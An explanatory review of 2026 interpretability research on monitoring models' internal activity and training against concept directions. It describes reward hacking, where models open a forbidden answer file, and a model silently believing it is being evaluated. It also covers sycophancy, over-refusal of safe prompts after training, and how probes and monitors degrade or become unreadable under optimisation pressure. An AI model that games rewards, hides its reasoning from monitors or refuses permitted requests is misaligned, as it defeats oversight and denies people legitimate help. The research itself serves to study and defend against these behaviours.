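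The interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic is prioritising the monitoring of models' internal activity. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the company increasingly needs interpretability to catch misaligned behaviour as it happens, during training and deployment. The team now concentrates on misalignment that models don't express in words, partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who read only the text may therefore miss more.

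*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which one language model turns an activation into a text description and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The descriptions can be false because training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so the researchers checked these cases with other methods, including variations of the prompts.

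A monitor that passes its tests today may fail later. Further training can change how the model represents the concept, particularly if it penalises the monitor's readings, and new users can submit texts in which the old correlations no longer hold. More generally, the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops. Teams should therefore repeat the tests whenever the model, the prompts or the data change substantially.

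| Purpose | Test | Explanation it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Edit only a named nuisance, with placebo edits for comparison | The score follows the nuisance |
| Monitor | Test on new prompt wordings and data sources | The direction is specific to one wording or format |
| Monitor | Compare with word counts and directions without the concept | Surface features are enough to get the same score |
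| Monitor | Repeat the tests after changes to the model or data | The old validation no longer applies |
| Intervention | Add random directions with an equal side effect | Any equally disruptive push would work |
| Intervention | Vary the strength and reverse the sign | The effect is general damage |
| Intervention | Measure abilities not used to choose the strength | The push harms something else |
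| Claim that the model uses a direction | Ablate it and compare with random ablations | The behaviour doesn't depend on the direction |
| Claim about one output | Rerun the same prompt with and without the edit | The output would have been the same anyway |

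## Training a model against a concept direction

Developers can use a concept direction while a model is still learning, as well as to monitor or steer it afterwards. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, published in November 2026, researchers at Goodfire add a penalty on an unwanted concept to the training objective, so that training minimises

task loss + c × penalty,

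where c sets the penalty's strength. They add it because the task loss often can't distinguish a good solution from a bad one. A model that passes a test by solving the problem can earn the same reward as one that looks up the answer.

Unlike steering, training changes the network's weights, so the concept's direction can change too.

### Expression and reliance

The penalty can target either expression or reliance. Expression is how much of a concept the model's outputs or activations contain, and reliance is how much a decision depends on the concept. A model that screens job applications may represent an applicant's gender, but it doesn't rely on gender if its score would stay the same when only the gender changed. To refuse a harmful request, a model has to rely on recognising harm, but its reply should not express harm.

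To penalise expression, researchers can use a detector to score each text the model writes and subtract the score from the reward. The detector can read the hidden states of the model in training, of a frozen copy, or of a different model given the same text. If it reads the model in training, researchers can treat the score as a plain number, so that training changes only which texts the model tends to write. Or they can let gradients flow through the score, so that training also changes the hidden states a given text produces. The second option can lower the score without changing the text.

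Reliance depends on the model's own computation, so nobody can measure it from a single output. Let s(h) be the score for a decision that the later layers compute from the hidden state h. The simplest reliance penalty is the average of

(∇s(h)·v)²,

where v is the concept direction, scaled to length 1. The gradient ∇s(h) is the vector of causal weights for the decision, so the penalty is the squared effect of a small push along v. A variant called gradient × input multiplies the effect by h·v before squaring. Another, called shuffle, replaces the state's component along v with that of another example and measures how far the decision score moves.

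The Goodfire researchers prove that these penalties have the same solutions if the hidden states are fixed, the later layers are linear, and at least one of the solutions that best fit the task ignores v. Each penalty is then a positive multiple of (r·v)², where r is the later layers' weight vector, so it is zero only if r is perpendicular to v. Under these conditions, the choice of v matters much more than the choice of penalty formula.

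### Why reliance needs the pattern

Changing the concept moves the hidden state h along the pattern, so a linear decision score r·h does not depend on the concept exactly when r is perpendicular to the pattern. Making r perpendicular to the filter does not guarantee this, which is why the filter did so badly in most of Pahde and colleagues' repairs of image classifiers.

The Goodfire paper adds a second argument, based on how much the hidden state varies in each direction. For a direction u of length 1, let R² be the squared correlation between u·h and the concept label, and let V be the variance of u·h. The filter maximises R² alone, while the mean difference maximises the product R²V. In the two-number example used earlier, with both classes pooled, the values are:

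| Direction | R² | V | R²V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, (0.71, −0.71) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Mean difference, (1, 0) | 0.33 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| First principal component, (0.92, 0.38) | 0.25 | 3.41 | 0.85 |

The first principal component is the direction in which the states vary most, whatever the cause. All three directions belong to the family of directions that maximise R²V^g. Setting g to 0 gives the filter, setting it to 1 gives the mean difference, and very large values approach the principal component. The regularised probes that Sadeghi and Becker compared stop at the mean difference.

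A decision layer is likely to use directions in which activations vary a lot. If training penalizes a direction with little variance, such as the filter, the layer can still use the concept through other directions.

### Birds and backgrounds

The main test of these ideas uses Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto landscapes, in which the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. The Goodfire researchers built a version with 2,066 training images in which every landbird is on land and every waterbird is on water, so the background predicts the label as well as the bird does. The 256 test birds each appear on both backgrounds. The researchers report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

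The missing information came from 64 other birds, each shown on both backgrounds. The average difference between the two versions gives the background direction, without any labels for the type of bird. Each pair differs only in its background, so the average should contain little else.

To compare directions, the researchers froze the image network, DINOv2, and trained only the layers after it, using the gradient × input penalty. Worst-group accuracy was about 90% with the mean difference, about 80% with the weights of a logistic probe fitted to the same images, and 61–63% with the Fisher discriminant (the filter at g = 0). Accuracy levelled off between g = 1 and g = 2 and fell beyond that. The mean difference was therefore one of several directions that worked about equally well, and in one of the two setups a direction at a slightly higher g did 1.5 points better.

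They then trained the whole network. Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%, while the reliance penalties reached 93–97.7%.

To get these results, the researchers had to re-estimate the direction during training. With a fixed direction, the network stopped responding along it but began to represent the background along another one, because the background still predicted every training label. In the main runs, the researchers therefore recomputed the mean difference every 100 steps. In a separate test, recomputing it every 50 steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%. With 5,000 steps between updates, the network came to rely on the background again each time, and accuracy dropped sharply after each update before recovering.

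One direction may also be too few. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, using data in which every patient with a collapsed lung also had a chest drain, the usual treatment. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for training on balanced data. They had Claude Opus 5.5 inspect sparse autoencoder features and select those that marked tubes or other irrelevant cues. Penalising eight directions derived from these features worked better than penalising one, and several versions matched or exceeded balanced training. The test set had only 25 patients per group, so small differences between methods mean little.

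### Sycophancy

OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, becomes more sycophantic during direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training stage that makes preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones. After DPO, it changes its answers to multiple-choice questions more often when the user objects. Filtering out 30,000 pairs of replies chosen with a sycophancy direction reduced this behaviour only slightly, because the problem isn't visible in individual examples. A language model judge marked fewer than 1% of the replies as sycophantic, and more of these were rejected replies than preferred ones.

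The likely cause is an overall difference between the two models that wrote the replies. Qwen3-32B, which wrote the preferred replies, is more than ten times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones.

The Goodfire researchers computed a direction as the mean difference between replies that gave in to the user and replies that held firm. They first checked that such a direction could control the behaviour. Steering along it moved the share of changed answers between 0% and 90%, while a random direction lowered it only to 43%. They then penalised the direction's influence on the preference margin, which measures how strongly the model favours the preferred reply over the rejected one.

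With the gradient × input penalty, sycophancy stayed near its level before DPO, and the model kept nearly all of its gains on six benchmarks. The method also worked in models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Other reliance penalties, including shuffle, did not, so the penalty's formula can matter a great deal when the network is nonlinear and its hidden states can change. Subtracting a sycophancy score from the reward did no better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces both sycophancy and the benchmark gains.

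### Reward hacking

For expression, the Goodfire researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-9B on a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gives only a range for the target, and the exact number is in a file the model must not open. Under ordinary training, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates.

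The researchers then subtracted a score along a concept direction from each attempt's reward. Peeking nearly stopped within about ten updates, and in 96–98% of attempts the model solved the puzzle honestly, meaning only that it did not open the file. Subtracting a score along a random direction did not have this effect, and discarding the attempts in which the model peeked worked in only one of three runs. The target was always the lowest number in the range, so a model could also succeed by learning that pattern.

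The effect carried over to chess puzzles with a forbidden solution file, although the models never trained on chess. The original model peeked in 30% of these puzzles, the model given ordinary puzzle training in 99%, and the penalised models in at most 0.4%.

### Harmfulness

In the harmfulness experiments in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B that no longer refused requests. They penalised tokens that a harmfulness probe flagged and let gradients flow through the probe. The probe's score was the main training signal, with no separate task reward. They added a second penalty to keep each model's behaviour on ordinary requests close to the original.

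Training against a probe with fixed weights reduced the probe penalty to zero, but the model kept complying with harmful requests. The hidden states for harmful and harmless replies had both shifted across the probe's threshold, though the two groups remained separable. Updating the probe after every training step substantially reduced harmful compliance. The updated harmfulness probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training. A similar method raised Qwen3-14B's score on an honesty test from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with several.

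The Goodfire researchers compared this method with a reward based on a mean difference. They gave each generated reply to a frozen copy of the original model and scored that copy's hidden states. In their fixed-probe runs, Libon and colleagues froze only the probe, and the hidden states it read kept changing. For each model, the table shows the least harmful version that kept at least 95% of its general ability and answered at least 80% of a first set of safe prompts. The last column uses a separate set of safe prompts.

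| Model and training | Harmfulness score (0–1) | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before training | 0.70 | 91% |
| Mistral, continuously updated probe | 0.16 | 91% |
| Mistral, mean difference on a frozen copy | 0.01 | 67% |
| Llama, before training | 0.71 | 89% |
| Llama, continuously updated probe | 0.19 | 86% |
| Llama, mean difference on a frozen copy | 0.01 | 81% |

The frozen mean difference reduced harmfulness further, but the models, especially Mistral, also refused more safe requests. The researchers ran each setting only once. The comparison also changes both the direction and the way its score enters training. When the researchers used probes as rewards on the frozen copy, the mean difference still did better, particularly when they forced replies to begin with a compliant phrase. But they had tuned the other settings for the mean difference, which gave it an advantage.

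The mean difference works better here, which is somewhat surprising because scoring a text is a detection task and the filter should be the better detector. The filter may do worse because it depends on the covariance of the texts used to fit it, and the model's replies become less like those texts during training.

Longer training with the frozen copy created a different problem, as the models stopped answering many safe prompts. Mistral answered only 40% of them after 400 updates, and Llama only 58% after 1,000. Their replies to harmful prompts scored as harmless but had grown into long moralising passages or strings of refusals.

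### Five levels of monitoring

To describe how much of a monitor has to change before it works again after this kind of training, the Goodfire paper defines five levels:

| Level | Monitor |
|---|---|
| 1 | The original linear probe |
| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer |
| 3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer |
| 4 | A probe at a different layer |
| 5 | A different model that reads the input or output |

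A monitor at level 5 can detect the concept in a text, but doesn't show that the trained model still represents it.

In the language models, a new linear probe was enough to detect the concept wherever the original probe had degraded. The table gives AUROCs, except for peeking, where it gives balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes).

| Concept and training | Original probe, before | Original probe, after | New linear probe, after |
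|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, reliance penalty | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Peeking, gradients through the score | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Peeking, score used only as a reward | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmfulness, gradients through the probe | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

When the harmfulness score was used only as a reward during training, the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86. This held whether the direction came from probe weights or the mean difference, so the monitor kept working because of how the score was used in training, not because of which direction was chosen. The perfect result for sycophancy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test replies used the same ten fixed sentence patterns, such as "I stand corrected", that the new probe had trained on.

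Libon and colleagues also found that new linear probes fitted to the trained model still detected harmfulness (AUROC 0.85 to 0.90) and dishonesty (0.98 to 0.99). Moving an old probe to another layer would have helped less than fitting a new one. In the Goodfire version of the experiment, the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 upwards, although the penalty applied at layer 19.

A concept's direction can rotate without disabling its detector, so measuring the rotation doesn't show whether a monitor has failed. With the frozen-copy reward, the harmfulness mean difference in Mistral turned by about 50 degrees, yet the original probe's AUROC was still 0.84. In the two-number example, if the mean difference changed from (2, 0) to (4, 2), it would turn by 27 degrees, but the filter (1, −1) would still measure a gap of 2 between the classes.

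Training can also erase a concept from a layer, as happened in some of the bird classifiers when the researchers penalized gradient × input at the last layer. That penalty contains the factor h·v, so the network can reduce the penalty either by ignoring the background or by no longer representing it. The hidden states for land and water backgrounds merged, and even a new nonlinear probe could not tell them apart. With the plain gradient penalty, the classifier stopped relying on the background, but the original probe still detected it almost perfectly.

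### Removing linear information

A concept can also remain in a layer in a form that no linear probe can read well. The clearest example comes from least-squares concept erasure (*LEACE*; Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), which edits hidden states so that their covariance with the concept label is zero. This makes the class averages equal. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), no edit of its kind can do this with a smaller average squared change.

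LEACE uses the filter to estimate how much of the concept a state contains, then subtracts that amount along the pattern. In the two-number example, where h₁ = 2y + d + e and h₂ = d, the filter's estimate is h₁ − h₂. Subtracting it from h₁ leaves the state (d, d), apart from a constant. Ordinary ablation along the pattern leaves (0, d), so it also removes the distractor d from h₁. With all quantities measured from their averages, the mean squared change is 2 for LEACE and 3 for ablation. If the label of each text is known, a version called Oracle LEACE can subtract the class difference directly, which reduces the change to 1.

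The Goodfire researchers applied LEACE at layer 9 of DINOv2 while training the whole network on the bird task. At that layer, the original background direction had an AUROC of 0.44 and a new linear probe reached only 0.59, but nonlinear probes stayed above 0.98. Linear probes could detect the background again within two layers.

The way activations varied together still encoded the background. Suppose the states (h₁, h₂) for land are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those for water are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes average (0, 0), so LEACE leaves the states unchanged, and no linear probe can separate the classes. But the absolute value of h₁ + h₂ is 2 for land and 0 for water, and a later layer can compute it with two simple nonlinear units. A linear probe can then read the background from the result.

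*Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that equal averages don't guarantee an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because AUROC depends on the order of scores rather than their averages. For example, if the scores are 1, 1 and −2 in one class and −1, −1 and 2 in the other, both classes average zero, but the first scores higher in only four of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.44.

Removing linear information, as LEACE did at layer 9, is therefore not the same as removing the concept.

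### The dispute over training on internal signals

Some safety researchers think developers should not train on internal signals at all, so that interpretability remains a held-out test that training has not influenced. If training penalises signs of deception in the hidden states and those signs disappear, the model may have become honest or the detector may have stopped working. *goodfire and training on interpretability*, a forum post, warns that optimisation pressure on an interpretability technique eventually degrades it. A reply to the post argues that choosing which parts of an update to apply doesn't solve this, because the pressure moves to the parts nobody understands.

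Nanda (2026), an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defends research on such training in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He argues that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, and that whether internal proxies are worse than behavioural ones is an empirical question. He adds that some goals, such as acting for the right reasons, may be easier to specify internally. He doesn't know whether using these methods on the most advanced models would be good overall, and doubts that interpretability is yet reliable enough to serve as the final test. A commenter replied that companies will adopt any useful method unless somebody has already shown that it hides bad behaviour, and that this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

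In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), Goodfire co-founder Thomas McGrath proposes using different tools for training and testing. Training needs tools that use little compute, while a test before deployment can use slow and thorough ones. He acknowledges that this is still hypothetical, and that tools built on the same assumptions could fail together.

A narrower disagreement is about probes that researchers keep updating. Nanda expects them to change behaviour more effectively than fixed probes, but worries that they will eventually make concepts hard to probe, because each update adds pressure on the model to become unreadable. Libon and colleagues' results support his expectation. New linear probes still worked after their training, though they trained for at most 50 steps, which may be too few to test his worry. When the Goodfire researchers trained a toy network for 6,000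 steps, frequent updates to a linear erasure left the concept readable only by a nonlinear probe. With less frequent updates, a linear probe could still read it.

People also disagree about whether using a score only as a reward is safer than letting gradients flow through it. One commenter on Nanda's post guessed that rewards would be less safe, because a model that learns to avoid one probe through rewards might avoid others too. The peeking and harmfulness experiments suggest the opposite, since the original probes survived much better when the score was only a reward. But Goodfire, which develops such methods, ran these experiments on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Its researchers leave open whether the results will hold for the largest models and much longer training runs.
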